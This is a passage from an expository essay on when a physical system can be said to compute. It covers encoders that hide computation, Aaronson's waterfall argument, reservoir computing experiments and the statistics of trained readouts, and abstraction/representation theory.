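f(t, t′, φ(y)) ⊆ φ(g(t, t′, y))

for every abstract state y and all times t and t′. In words, any physical state that stands for y must evolve into one that stands for whatever y becomes. The condition on φ is that the sets for different abstract states never overlap. Each physical state therefore stands for at most one abstract state, and running φ backwards gives the decoding.

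The non-overlap requirement rules out the crudest version of the precomputed XOR, in which the encoder puts the adder into the same state for inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0). But adding a spare wire that only stores the second digit makes the two states different, so the encoding passes. The definition also accepts the band rule, because "near 0 or 2 volts" and "near 1 volt" are sets that don't overlap.

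Wolpert and Korbel acknowledge that φ can perform computation unnoticed. People who ask what a system computes very often assume, almost always without saying so, that the encoding and decoding do nothing substantial. In the extreme case, the encoder produces the finished result and f only has to be the identity map.

A less obvious case comes from fluid dynamics. Mathematicians have constructed idealised flows that are "Turing-complete" in the special sense that the path through a certain point enters a certain region if and only if a given Turing machine halts on a given input. Users usually want the machine's output as well. To get it, they would have to encode a guess at the output in the starting point, run a separate flow for each possible guess, and use a second system to detect which one succeeds. The constructions do not include this second system, and Wolpert and Korbel do not count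 the flows as emulating Turing machines.

Their remedy for hidden computation is to limit the time or memory a computer would need to work out the encoding and decoding. A natural limit is polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. The limit also makes practical sense, because if the encoding took longer, nobody could set up the device for a long input in reasonable time, and a slow decoding would delay the answer.

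The limit's effect depends on the target. A computer can work out XOR, or tell two recorded tones apart, well within polynomial time, so an encoder that respects the limit could still do all the computing. If the target can't be computed in polynomial time, the encoder can no longer do it all alone. But Wolpert and Korbel concede that the limit may then be too strict, because someone studying a very powerful system might want to allow encodings as powerful as the system itself.

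They suggest relaxing the condition in such cases. Let e(y) be the particular physical state that the encoder picks for y. The relaxed condition requires a fast program K that converts t, t′ and y into another abstract state y* and another time t*, such that

e(y) = g(t, t*, y*).

The encoder may therefore be as powerful as the target computation, but no more powerful. But K could return y and t′ unchanged. The encoder would then compute g(t, t′, y), the final result, and the device would again only have to hold its state. Non-overlap does not prevent this when the target computation keeps different states distinct.

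*Computational Dynamical Systems* (Cotler and Rezchikov, 2024) shows that restrictions on the encoding can still have real consequences. The paper limits the running time of the encoder and decoder, since simulation otherwise becomes essentially trivial. It also studies *robust* encodings, in which each abstract state corresponds to a region of physical states with some thickness, so that small errors in setting up the system do no harm.

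Some systems then provably cannot simulate a universal Turing machine, a machine that can run any program. One short proof concerns a system whose space of states has finite volume and whose motion preserves volume. Suppose it simulates a machine that counts upwards for ever. Each number needs its own region, and the motion must carry all of each region into the next, so no region can be smaller than the one before it. Infinitely many such regions cannot fit into a finite volume. Cotler and Rezchikov prove a similar result for a broad class of chaotic systems, and construct a smooth motion of a disc that is robustly universal. The impossibility results hold whatever time limit one chooses, because they depend on the thickness of the regions, which no extra work by the encoder can overcome.

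### Does the waterfall help?

The theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson compares how hard it is to solve a problem with and without the device. His example is a version of Putnam's argument with a waterfall in place of the rock. With suitable labels on n of its initial states and on the final states they lead to, the waterfall carries out any chosen reordering of the numbers 1 to n. That reordering might represent a chess program.

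Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, considers what someone would need to play chess using a waterfall. They would need an efficient procedure for turning a chess position into an initial state of the waterfall and reading a good move off the final state. He thinks it overwhelmingly likely that any such procedure would solve the chess problem itself, without using the waterfall in an essential way. He conjectures that for every chess program that can consult the waterfall, there is an equally good program that cannot and that needs similar time and memory. He offers no proof, and notes that nobody could be certain without detailed knowledge of the physics of waterfalls. If the conjecture is true, it gives a reason to deny that waterfalls compute chess moves that doesn't depend on what an observer takes their states to mean.

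The test distinguishes the two ways of getting XOR from an adder. When the encoder works out the answer in advance, a wire can replace the adder without making anything harder. When the decoder uses the band rule, removing the adder leaves two separate voltages, and the rule applies to only one. The user would have to combine the digits in some other way, so the adder saves a small step. The tone-discriminating wire saves nothing, because its reading instrument would work just as well connected directly to the source.

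Aaronson considers only "reasonable" encodings of the waterfall's states, which may seem to assume his conclusion. He replies that every computational problem includes a choice of encoding. Factoring is trivial if whole numbers are given as lists of their prime factors, but this does not make factoring easy in the usual sense. Similarly, if the encoding of the waterfall's states already contained solutions to chess problems, simulating the waterfall would no longer be only a problem about waterfalls.

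Complexity theorists have had to rule out the same trick when defining the "hardest" problems solvable in polynomial time. A problem L is hardest if a program with a black box for L can solve all the others, provided the program is held to a stricter limit than polynomial time, for instance working memory that grows only as the logarithm of the input's length. Without the stricter limit, the program could ignore the box and do the work itself, so every problem in the class would count as hardest. Aaronson concludes that a claim that two computations are equivalent has content only if one can show the equivalence by means too weak to solve either problem. This suggests limiting Wolpert and Korbel's encoders to less computing power than the target computation requires, rather than to polynomial time.

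A forum post, *Refuting Searle's wall, Putnam's rock, and Johnson's popcorn* (2024), replaces the rock with a list of consecutive integers. Pairing the integers with a program requires running the program somewhere else first, as labeling Searle's wall does. One commenter objected that the mapping does nothing once it is made, while the changes it interprets still happen in the rock. The poster replied that the computing happened when someone made the mapping, and that a delay between the two does not move the computing into the rock, just as the delay before a nerve impulse reaches the fingers does not mean that fingers think. Another commenter accepted the criterion but denied that it refutes anyone, because it rules out some interpretations without settling which of the others is correct.

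### Ranking the interpretations

Konkoli (2015), in *A Perspective on Putnam’s Realizability Theorem in the Context of Unconventional Computation*, treats Putnam's theorem as a challenge to everyone who looks for computers in unusual materials. He asks which automaton a given system *naturally* implements, and tries to settle the question by ranking the computations the system could perform. His answer is the automaton that yields the most computing power for the least effort to realise, and he presents a general algorithm for finding it.

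By this standard, the adder's natural computation is presumably addition. Reading the voltage as a number takes little equipment and preserves all three possible results, from which a user can later obtain AND, OR or XOR. Decoding the voltage as XOR takes an extra threshold and preserves less information. But an adder with a laptop as its decoder has far more computing power and also needs far more equipment. Any ranking must therefore weigh computing power against equipment, and the appropriate weighting will depend on the purpose.

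He also uses Putnam's rock to separate a substrate from its interface, the equipment that connects the substrate to the problem. An engineer who wanted to run a complex automaton on a rock would need so much auxiliary equipment that the equipment would do the computing. The power of the interface must therefore be assessed separately. In reservoir computing, a fixed dynamical system responds to inputs and a simple trained readout extracts the answer. One proposal from this field is that the readout should have no memory, so that past inputs can affect it only through the system's present state. This prevents a readout from telling tones apart by itself, because a frequency cannot be determined from one instantaneous voltage, but it still allows the band rule, which needs no memory.

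*A Simplicity Criterion for Physical Computation* (Millhouse, 2019) ranks interpretations by their simplicity. An interpretation maps physical states to machine states, and machine inputs to interventions in the physical system. Its score is its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes both mappings. *Implementation and Interpretation* (Williams, 2023) explains the score as the minimum information someone needs to use the system as that kind of machine. The lower the score, the more genuinely the system implements the machine.

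The mapping that makes a wall run WordStar scores badly on Kolmogorov complexity if it has to contain a record of the whole run. But Kolmogorov complexity measures a program's length, not its running time. A program that finds good chess moves by trying every continuation is short but would take an extremely long time to finish. An encoder could use this program to find the move and then store the answer in the waterfall, and the interpretation would still score well. A limit on running time rules out this encoder, so it is better to use both measures.

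### How much computation does recognition take?

Applying any of these mappings also takes some computation. In *The Role of Observers in Computations*, Leupold (2018) asks how much an observer needs in order to recognise a computation. He argues that the common accounts all map something onto the states of a process, so anyone applying the mapping has to observe the process and analyse the form of what they see. He proposes to model the observer as a *monadic transducer*, a simple finite-state machine that reads a description of the process's current state and writes a single symbol.

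An observer with one threshold could recognise AND and OR in the adder but not XOR, while an observer with two could recognise all three. Even when recognition takes effort, the observer is not necessarily doing the computing, because checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. In an example that Aaronson takes from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, most people can easily confirm that 43 × 37 = 1,591 but would struggle to find the prime factors of 1,591. An observer who can multiply but not factor could therefore recognise a device that factors numbers, even though the observer has not done the factoring.

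### Gates too small for complexity theory

Complexity theory describes how the resources a computation needs grow with the size of its input, but a two-digit XOR has a fixed size. An encoder for it needs at most a table with four entries, which any of the limits above would allow. Aaronson discusses the same complaint about chess. Perfect play on an 8 × 8 board might take about 10⁶⁰ steps, but because that number is a constant, the game is strictly easy under a theory of growth rates. He replies that such ridiculous constants are rare in practice, and that growth rates therefore have explanatory force until proven otherwise. This defence is reasonable for chess, which extends naturally to larger boards, but less helpful for a gate that is not meant to be enlarged.

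XOR belongs to several families of gates, so how the adder's share grows with the number of inputs depends on which family we choose. "An odd number of inputs are 1", "exactly one input is 1" and "the inputs are not all the same" agree for two inputs but disagree for three. With an adder for n inputs, the decoder needs only a single band for "exactly one" or "not all the same", however large n is. For "an odd number", the decoded answer has to change n times as the sum rises, so the decoder's work grows. Aaronson raises the same problem with the question of whether 432,150 is composite, which is a hard kind of question for large numbers in general but an easy kind for large numbers that end in 0.

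For some families of functions, limiting the encoder and decoder can show that the adder contributes to the computation. Theorists proved in the 1980s that circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates cannot compute whether an odd number of n inputs are 1 if the number of layers stays fixed as n grows and the number of gates grows only polynomially. An encoder and decoder limited to such circuits therefore cannot compute this, even together. They can if they also have an adder with n threshold detectors on its output, provided that the voltage levels stay far enough apart to distinguish. The answer is 1 if, for some odd k, the sum has passed the k-th threshold but not the next. With two inputs the adder makes no such difference, because a few gates can compute XOR without it.

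Kolmogorov complexity applies to a single gate, but it doesn't avoid the problem of size, because the score depends on the language the programs are written in. Changing the language can shift scores by up to a fixed amount. That shift is negligible for a mapping as long as the one that makes a wall run WordStar, but it could reverse the ranking of the decoders that give AND and XOR on an adder, which differ by only one comparison.

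### Where the device ends

Ordinary computers need encoders too, so using one doesn't disqualify a device from computing. A keyboard turns "7919" into the same electrical signals whether the program will double the number or test if it is prime. The encoder that precomputes XOR, by contrast, would have to change if the user wanted AND instead.

Wolpert and Korbel describe a more general case. A universal machine takes a program p and some data x, and runs p on x. To make it compute a chosen function, a user fixes p and encodes every x as the pair (p, x). The same machine performs infinitely many computations under different encodings, but each encoding only attaches a fixed text to the data. Someone has to write p, but only once and without knowing x. Real computers also do some precomputing. A compiler, which translates a programmer's text into machine instructions, often works out 60 ×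 60 × 24 during translation, so the finished program only has to load 86,400.

Whether the decoder does the computing also depends on where one draws the boundary of the device. Suppose someone solders the two threshold detectors of the band rule onto the adder's circuit board, with a gate to combine their outputs. The board now outputs 0 or 1 volt, and a single threshold reads XOR from it. Most engineers would call the board an XOR gate, although it contains the same adder and detectors as before. Godfrey-Smith's bucket of water likewise becomes part of a vending machine if the boundary includes the device that sorts the ripples.

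The boundary is partly a matter of choice, but the effect of removing a component is not. If a wire from one input replaces the adder on the finished board, the board no longer gives XOR. The chess apparatus can play as well without the waterfall as with it, if Aaronson's conjecture is right.

The boundary is harder to draw for the liquid crystal discriminator. The evolutionary search chose the five constant voltages and the switch settings, which could count as part of the device or part of the interface. They were the same for both tones, so they cannot have indicated which tone was playing, although they did contain whatever information about the task the search had produced. But the signal passed through the switches and the recorder, so these could in principle have helped separate the tones. Thompson's averaging instrument did help separate them until he recalibrated his scoring.

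## Measuring what the material contributes

Only an experiment can show whether the switches and recorder helped the liquid crystal separate the tones. The experimenter changes one part of the apparatus, keeps the rest the same, and compares the scores. Such comparisons are easiest to interpret in reservoir computing, which divides a device into an untrained material and a readout simple enough that its computational power can be calculated.

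### A fixed material and a trained readout

The method began with recurrent neural networks, whose connections form loops, so the network's present state depends on past inputs. The usual training method adjusts every connection, which is slow and often unstable (Nakajima, 2020, *Physical reservoir computing*). In the early 2000s, researchers proposed keeping the looped connections fixed and training only the connections to the output.

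Stepney (2024), in *Physical reservoir computing*, a tutorial, writes the standard version as a state equation and a readout equation:

x(t + 1) = f(ρW x(t) + Wᵤ u(t))

v(t + 1) = Wᵥ x(t)

Here u(t) is the input at step t, and x(t) is the state, a list of N numbers. The matrices W and Wᵤ, which contain fixed random numbers, mix the previous state with the new input. The factor ρ sets how strongly the previous state affects the new one, and f is a function such as tanh that compresses large values. The output v is a weighted sum of the state's N numbers, and training changes only the weights, Wᵥ.

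To train the readout, the experimenter feeds in a stream of inputs, discards the first stretch while the effects of earlier activity die out, and records each later state with the correct output. A single least-squares calculation finds the weights that minimize the average squared error. The calculation uses the recorded states but never W or f, so a physical object can replace the whole state equation, as long as inputs can disturb it and instruments can take N readings from it. Maass (2010), in *Liquid State Machines*, mentions using even "found" physical objects. Stepney's examples include carbon nanotubes and octopus arms, and she remarks in her tutorial that nearly every substrate "reservoirs" to some degree.

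The object must respond in the same way whenever it receives the same inputs, even if it starts from a different state. Nakajima calls this the echo state property. When it holds, the state depends only on the inputs so far:

x(t) = φ(u(t−1), u(t−2), …)

A readout ψ must then make ψ(φ(u(t−1), u(t−2), …)) close to the target. Because φ belongs to the material and ψ to the readout, we can in principle study their contributions separately. The rock states in Putnam's proof fail the condition because they never recur, so none of the states used to train a readout would appear the next day. Chalmers's tape recorder also fails, because a reservoir's memory must fade and a recorder keeps its first input for ever.

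### Kirby's comparison with Putnam

One reservoir can serve many readouts at once. Nakajima counts this as an advantage because training a second readout does not disturb the first. But it also means a single bucket of water could be said to perform any number of tasks at the same time, which seems similar to Putnam's conclusion about rocks.

Kirby (2009), in *Putnamizing the Liquid State*, develops the comparison with Putnam's rock. Suppose a network must learn to imitate a finite-state automaton from example input sequences and their correct outputs. The reservoir turns each input sequence into a path through a high-dimensional space. The readout divides that space into regions and treats all states in a region alike, much as Putnam grouped the states of his rock. The grouping is also partly arbitrary, since two training runs on the same reservoir may divide the space differently.

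Kirby imagines a "hermeneutic demon" who can match the states of a pail of water to any program. He argues that reservoir computing rules out such arbitrary matching because the readout's grouping has to serve the problem at hand.

How much the constraint excludes depends on what counts as serving the problem. Kirby says that the training set determines the problem, but he also hopes that the network will match the automaton on arbitrary input sequences. In one of his examples, a 1988 network with ten untrained units learned to report whether it had received an odd number of 1s. A readout that was right only about the training sequences might have found a grouping that fits them and nothing else, which the demon could also do. The demand for correct answers to new inputs is therefore the stronger part of Kirby's reply, and a counting argument shows how little fitting the training set can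 establish.

### Four readings, sixteen gates

A gate with two inputs has four input cases. Suppose an experimenter takes four readings in each case and arranges them in a 4 × 4 table R, with one row per case. A linear readout with weights w gives the four outputs Rw. If no row is a weighted sum of the others, R has an inverse, and the weights

w = R⁻¹y

give any desired list y of four outputs exactly. There are sixteen lists of four 0s and 1s, so the same readings yield all sixteen gates.

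In *Optimization of a Hydrodynamic Computational Reservoir through Evolution*, Pierro, Heiney and colleagues (2023) used this fact to tune a simulated reservoir of shallow water. Their target was XNOR, which gives 1 when the two digits are equal. Each digit set the amplitude or frequency of its own wave, and the readings were the water's height at one point at four moments. An evolutionary search adjusted the waves and the moments to maximise the size of R's determinant, which is zero when the rows are not independent. Because the search never used the target outputs, its best solutions would also work for AND or OR with only the weights changed.

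If the material merely adds the effects of its two inputs, as the adder does, the rows of R are dependent, and no weighted sum of the four readings gives XOR or XNOR. Four independent readings therefore show that the two inputs interacted somewhere between the encoder and the readout. In Pierro and colleagues' model, the interaction must take place in the simulated water, because the encoder treats each digit separately, the waves add as they enter, and the readings are plain heights. The equation for the water includes a term that multiplies the height by its own slope, which makes waves affect one another.

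Few real materials add their inputs perfectly, so almost any of them could work in principle. But a slight interaction is hard to use. If the readings depart from perfect addition by a thousandth of a volt, the readout has to magnify both that difference and the noise about a thousand times to produce a 1. Pierro and colleagues found that randomly chosen encodings gave nearly identical waves for all four cases.

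Their search raised the determinant to 11.8, from 0.0115 in an earlier version with hand-picked settings. The determinant of a 4 × 4 table grows with the fourth power of the readings, so multiplying every reading by 5.7 would have the same effect without making the cases easier to tell apart relative to the size of the readings. But the shapes of the waves also changed. With the best amplitude encoding, each input case produced a large peak at a different one of the four moments.

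### Cover's count

Cover's formula extends the count to any number of cases. Let S be the number of cases and N the number of readings, including a constant if the readout may add one. A linear readout with a threshold at zero can label the cases with 0s and 1s in

C(S, N) = 2 × [(S−1 choose 0) + (S−1 choose 1) + … + (S−1 choose N−1)]

different ways, where (a choose b) is the number of ways to pick b things from a. The formula assumes that the readings are in general position, meaning that no N cases (or all of them, if there are fewer than N) have dependent rows.

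We can derive the formula by adding cases one at a time. Each labelling the readout could already produce is still possible with at least one label for the new case. Both labels are possible if the boundary between 0s and 1s can pass exactly through the new case without changing the other labels. Forcing the boundary through a given point leaves one fewer reading free to vary, so C(S + 1, N) = C(S, N) + C(S, N − 1). The formula follows because a single case can always have either label.

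| Readings, including any constant | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible labellings of four cases, out of 16 | 2 | 8 | 14 | 16 |

A readout that takes a constant and the two raw digits as its three readings can produce fourteen of the sixteen two-input gates, all except XOR and XNOR.

When there are no more cases than readings, the formula gives 2ˢ, so the readout can produce every possible labelling. A perfect score is then not evidence about the task, because the readout would have scored perfectly even if the answers had been chosen by coin toss. With twice as many cases as readings, the readout can produce exactly half of all labellings. With ten readings and 100 cases, it can produce only about three in every 10¹⁸, so a perfect score would be extremely unlikely if the answers were unrelated to the readings.

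Readings from real devices are noisy and seldom in general position, so experimenters may prefer to measure directly how well the readout can fit arbitrary answers. They can shuffle the correct answers among the cases and retrain the readout. If it fits the shuffled answers as well as the real ones, the original score reflects the number of weights. Stepney advises using far more training samples than readings and testing the trained readout on independent data.

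A two-input gate has only four input cases, and the readout is trained on all of them, so none are left to serve as independent test data. Repeating the four cases shows whether the readings are stable, but not whether the readout generalizes to new inputs. Pierro and colleagues' second task does allow that test. They trained a readout with eight readings on eight points of a smooth S-shaped curve, so it could have fitted any eight values, and then measured its error at 200 other points. Settings with larger determinants tended to give smaller errors, and this trend accounted for about 69% of the variation on logarithmic scales. However, even the best settings had somewhat large errors. Pierro and colleagues suggest this is because the search rewarded readings that differ between inputs but did nothing to keep the readings for similar inputs similar.

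The encoder also did more in this second task, splitting each number into three decimal digits and giving each digit its own wave. Splitting a number into digits is already a nonlinear operation. One could measure how much the water added by applying the same linear readout directly to the digits and comparing the results.

### Thresholds chosen after recording

Freedom can come from the choice of threshold as well as from the number of weights. Suppose researchers look for logic gates in a living material such as a fungus. They send in pairs of electrical pulses for the four input cases, record the voltage at an electrode, and afterwards choose a threshold above which the response counts as 1.

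If the four voltages differ, moving the threshold from top to bottom produces five functions. Two are constant, and the other three are gates of some kind. Every electrode will therefore yield gates, even if it picks up only noise. If the researchers are also allowed to count a low voltage as 1, each electrode yields eight functions, which matches Cover's count for one reading and a constant.

Finding one particular gate is only a little harder. For XOR, the responses to (0, 1) and (1, 0) must be the two highest of the four. If the voltages are pure noise, this happens at one electrode in six. With ten electrodes, the chance that at least one shows XOR is 1 − (5/6)¹⁰, or about 84%.

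In this procedure the researchers fix the pulses and the electrode positions in advance, but they choose the threshold and which electrode to read afterwards, and perhaps even which gate to look for. The number of gates they find therefore depends heavily on how many recordings they search. To check a gate, they can keep the chosen electrode and threshold and record again, which is a practical form of Copeland's demand that nobody draw up the labelling after the fact. Under a fixed threshold, noise produces XOR at most one time in sixteen, and three times in a row at most once in 4,096. The researchers could also run the original search on recordings made without pulses, to see how many gates it finds when there is no input to compute with.

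### The bucket

In 2003 Chrisantha Fernando and Sampsa Sojakka built a reservoir computer from a tank of water. *Analogue and Physical Reservoir Computing Using Water Waves* (2023) describes the apparatus. Electric motors made waves at eight places in a small transparent tank, and a camera filmed the projected pattern at five frames per second and 320 × 240 pixels. A computer cleaned up each image and reduced it to a smaller set of numbers for the readout. The readout was a perceptron, which computes a weighted sum and applies a threshold.

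The first task was XOR. Each digit controlled one motor, so the input (0, 0) left the water still and (1, 1) ran both motors. The perceptron learned the task, but it had about 700 readings for four input cases. Any set of images with independent readings would have been enough by Cover's count, and Fernando and Sojakka acknowledged that so many dimensions were excessive for XOR.

The images must still have departed from simple addition, but the water was not necessarily responsible. Low waves pass through each other and their heights add, so a camera that measured only those heights would have given the perceptron nothing it could use for XOR. Higher waves do interact, and *Analogue and Physical Reservoir Computing Using Water Waves* stresses that liquids are strongly nonlinear. But the curved surface also focuses the projected light unevenly, and the image processing may treat bright and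 dark regions differently. Any of these effects could have caused the departure from addition.

The second task was to distinguish twenty recordings of one person saying "zero" from twenty of the same person saying "one". A computer extracted the frequencies in each recording and used them to drive the motors. With the water, the perceptron classified about 99% of its training examples correctly, compared with about 75% for a perceptron trained without the water.

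This comparison makes the bucket more informative than most demonstrations of unusual computers, because it shows that the task was not already easy for the readout. As Pierro and colleagues describe it, the perceptron learned better when the inputs first went through the reservoir. But both figures are for training examples, and 40 recordings are few compared with 700 readings. Each recording gave several video frames, but frames from the same recording are too alike to count as separate cases. If the perceptron without water also had fewer readings, some of the improvement may have come from having more weights. A fairer comparison would give both perceptrons the same number of readings, perhaps by adding random nonlinear combinations of the speech data to the version without water, and test both on new recordings.

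### Removing and replacing the material

Applying the readout to the raw inputs removes the water, but it also removes the motors, the projected light, the camera and the image processing. If the score drops, something in the chain was useful. To find out whether it was the water, an experimenter has to remove only the water, and could start by running the motors and camera with an empty tank.

Stepney warns that interface and measuring devices may also respond physically to the inputs and add unwanted dynamics, and recommends isolating the system from them. Thompson's averaging instrument was an example. Stepney also notes that most experiments use ordinary computers to prepare the inputs and apply the output weights, and that any such preparation counts toward the total resources the computation uses. For example, a computer converted speech into frequencies for the bucket's motors. An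 experimenter who omitted that step from the comparison without water would credit the water with work the computer had done.

Replacing the material tests something different from removing it. The review *Analogue and Physical Reservoir Computing Using Water Waves* compares a simulated cluster of 125 air bubbles in water, whose sounds were used to predict an irregular time series, with a software network of 125 units. Over the first half of the test, the bubbles' average squared error was about 0.05, and the software's was about a hundred times smaller. The review also gives errors of about 0.005 for both systems over the whole test. The two figures for the bubbles cannot both be right, because the average over the whole test must be at least half the average over the first half, or about 0.025.

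Even with reliable figures, comparing two reservoirs would show which is better, but not whether either is needed. The simulation kept the sound waves weak so that the bubbles responded almost linearly, and their readings were close to pure sine waves. A linear readout of nearly linear bubbles can do little more than form weighted sums of past inputs. A more revealing comparison would apply the same readout to delayed copies of the input, without the bubbles. If that predicted the series just as well, the bubbles would have contributed only a memory of past inputs.

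### Memory and nonlinearity

A score on one task cannot distinguish a material's memory from its ability to combine inputs nonlinearly. The most common benchmark in the field, NARMA, requires both. In the ten-step version, each new value depends on the previous ten values and on the product of the current input with the input nine steps earlier. Stepney considers it unclear exactly what NARMA measures. Authors have also used different constants and input ranges, which makes their scores hard to compare.

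Some measures do not depend on a task. The simplest ask how many independent readings a material really provides. An experimenter feeds in many different inputs, arranges the readings in a matrix, and calculates the matrix's singular values, which say how much the readings vary in each independent direction. Counting those that are not zero gives the rank, but noise makes nearly all of them slightly positive, so the count depends on an arbitrary cutoff. Stepney describes an alternative, the effective rank,

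exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the i-th singular value divided by their total. If four readings vary equally in four directions, the effective rank is 4. If one direction accounts for 97% of the total and the others for 1% each, it is about 1.2. Unlike the determinant, it stays the same when every reading doubles.

*Memory capacity* measures how well a linear readout can recover old inputs. The experimenter sends in random numbers and trains one output vₖ to reproduce the input from k steps ago. The score for that delay is

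MCₖ = cov²(u(t−k), vₖ(t)) / (var u(t) × var vₖ(t))

which is 1 for perfect recall and 0 for none. The total over all delays cannot exceed N, the number of readings. A chain of N cells that passes each input along unchanged reaches this maximum, although all it does is store numbers.

*Information processing capacity* extends the idea to nonlinear functions. The targets include squares, cubes and products of past inputs, such as u(t−1) × u(t−2). These would overlap, since u³ is partly predictable from u, so Joni Dambre and colleagues used polynomials that are uncorrelated with one another to avoid counting any capacity twice. As Stepney reports, they proved in 2012 that for a system with fading memory the capacities for all the polynomials add up to N. A material with a fixed number of readings can therefore gain nonlinear capacity only by giving up some of its linear memory.

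XOR over time is a single product term in this scheme, because if the digits 0 and 1 become −1 and +1, the product of two successive digits is −1 exactly when they differ. A readout can compute XOR only if the system has capacity for that term, and the chain of cells has no capacity for it at any length.

Overfitting is again a problem when measuring these capacities. A readout with 50 readings and 5,000 training samples will appear to have a capacity of about 0.01 even when the target is random noise. A thousand such targets would add about 10 to a total whose true value cannot exceed 50. Stepney describes discarding the small values by ignoring long delays or by setting a minimum size.

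The measures also count whatever the encoder does as the material's contribution. Suppose the encoder squares each input and applies the result to a plain wire. If the inputs are spread evenly between −1 and +1, the wire's single reading has no linear memory capacity and a capacity of 1 for the square, the most that one reading can have. This is the profile of a strongly nonlinear device, although the wire only transmitted what it received. Isolating the wire's contribution would require measuring capacities relative to the signal that reaches the wire.

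### Nonlinear answers from linear physics

An additive material cannot produce XOR if the encoder handles each digit separately and the readout is linear. This assumes that the data act as a force on the material, as the motors do on the water. If the data instead change the material's settings, even a linear system can produce outputs that are nonlinear in the data.

Consider a lamp and two shutters, where a 1 opens a shutter and a 0 closes it. One detector measures light that has passed through a shutter set by the first digit, x₁. Another measures light that has passed through a shutter set by x₂. A third measures a beam that has to pass through both kinds of shutter in turn, so its reading is x₁x₂. A linear readout then gets XOR from

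x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂

The light behaves linearly throughout, so doubling the lamp's brightness doubles every reading. The product arises because the second shutter acts on the light the first lets through. If each filter transmits a fraction x of the light, a beam that goes through k filters keeps a fraction xᵏ. Enough passes through the filters can therefore supply the terms of any polynomial, and a linear readout can combine them.

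The same thing happens in a single air bubble under water, another example from *Analogue and Physical Reservoir Computing Using Water Waves*. When the surrounding pressure changes, the bubble settles at a new size and rings at a new frequency

f = √(3κP) / (2πR√ρ)

where P is the pressure, R the bubble's radius, ρ the density of water, and κ a constant of the gas, which the review takes to be 4/3. Since higher pressure also shrinks the bubble, R varies as P^(−1/4) for this value of κ, and the frequency varies as P^(3/4). Doubling the pressure therefore raises the frequency by about 68%. Small oscillations of the bubble are linear, but the frequency is a nonlinear function of the pressure because the pressure determines which oscillator is ringing. The review's simulated bubble turned a series of pressure steps into a series of tones, a task otherwise given to a trained software network.

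Whether such a system counts as linear depends on what the experimenter varies. The output is linear in the lamp's brightness but nonlinear in the digits. Replacing the lamp only rescales the weights, but removing a shutter from the third beam destroys the product, so the multiplication happens where the data act on the beam. Neither shutter receives both digits, which are combined only in the light. An engineer could still class the shutters as part of the encoder and conclude that the encoder multiplies, but this encoder meets the information theorists' condition that it treat each operand separately.

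The third detector would give the same readings in every case if a computer multiplied the digits and used the answer to control a single shutter. The light would then only carry the result. Cover's count, shuffled answers and capacity measurements cannot distinguish the two arrangements because the readings are identical. To tell them apart, someone has to trace the wires and see which digits reach which shutter.

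## Abstraction/representation theory

Anyone who traces the wires to the two shutters relies on a theory of how light and shutters behave. Such theories are central to the account of computing that Horsman and colleagues published in 2014, now called abstraction/representation theory, or AR theory. The group, made up of physicists and computer scientists, wanted a way to assess claims about unusual computing devices. They start from the idea that experimental science and computing both connect physical objects with mathematical ones, but in opposite directions.

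### Objects and their descriptions

The theory begins with a domain of physical objects, such as a switch on a wall, and a domain of abstract objects, such as the digits 0 and 1. H stands for a change from one physical state to another, and C for a change from one abstract state to another, such as a step in a calculation. The *representation relation*, R, connects the domains by taking a physical object p to its abstract description, R(p). This relation cannot be causal, because a digit cannot cause anything to happen to a switch. Horsman and colleagues find it in physics, where people use a wavefunction to describe an electron.

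The representation relation R depends on a theory. Horsman, Kendon and Stepney (2018), in *Abstraction/Representation Theory and the Natural Science of Computation*, give the example of a glass bead, which the mechanics of solid objects represents by its volume and optics represents by its refractive index and surface shape. R also involves arbitrary choices. Horsman, Stepney and colleagues (2026), in *When does a control system compute?*, let "up" on a switch represent 0 and "down" represent 1, and note that the opposite choice would be equally valid.

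Horsman (2015), in *Abstraction/Representation Theory for Heterotic Physical Computing*, insists that R is not a mathematical function, because p is the switch itself, not a description of it. By contrast, abstract interpretation, a method in computer science, relates a detailed model of a running program to a simpler one. Both models are mathematical objects, so a proof can establish that they match. The theory gives experiments so much weight because no proof can establish that a switch matches a digit.

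### The square

The central diagram is a square, with physical states along the bottom and abstract states along the top. The device's initial state, p, is at the bottom left, and its description, R(p), is directly above. Along the bottom, the device changes from p to H(p). Along the top, a calculation turns R(p) into C(R(p)), the theory's prediction. Someone then measures and describes the device's final state, which gives R(H(p)). This result and the prediction are both at the top right corner, and the square commutes if they agree.

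Since no theory or measurement is perfect, Horsman and colleagues ask only that the two results be close enough. The square commutes up to ε if

d(C(R(p)), R(H(p))) ≤ ε

where d is some measure of the distance between abstract states. The right size for ε depends on the purpose. A student who measures a well-studied superconducting device for an assignment can accept a larger one than a team that wants to know whether it has found the Higgs boson.

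Dehghani's condition, Π ∘ F = G ∘ Π, has the same form. But Π groups states that a physicist has already described mathematically, while R starts from the physical objects themselves.

### One gate, two representations

Suppose an AND gate uses 0 volts for 0 and 5 volts for 1, and a reading of v volts represents the number v/5. An engineer applies each pair of inputs and measures the output.

| Inputs | Calculated result | Measured output (volts) | Number it represents | Difference |
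|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 4.6 | 0.92 | 0.08 |

Each row is a separate square. All four commute if ε is 0.15, but the third does not if ε is 0.1, so the device is not an AND gate to that accuracy.

A small error in one gate can also become a large error in a circuit. If each gate in a chain outputs 92% of the level it receives, an initial level of 1 falls to about 0.66 after five gates, so the error grows from 0.08 after the first gate to about 0.34 after the fifth.

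Digital engineers avoid this problem by choosing a different representation. For example, any reading above 3.5 volts might represent 1, any reading below 1.5 volts 0, and readings in between nothing. All four outputs in the table then represent the right digit, so every difference is zero. If each gate also restores the full voltage, errors no longer build up along the chain. In their 2018 chapter, Horsman and colleagues explain that the gap between the two voltage ranges lets digital systems commute exactly, while continuous analogue devices have no such protection.

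The gate produced the same voltages under both representations, but it failed at ε = 0.1 under one and was perfect under the other. A claim about a device's accuracy is therefore incomplete without the representation used to read the device.

### Why instantiation has to be earned

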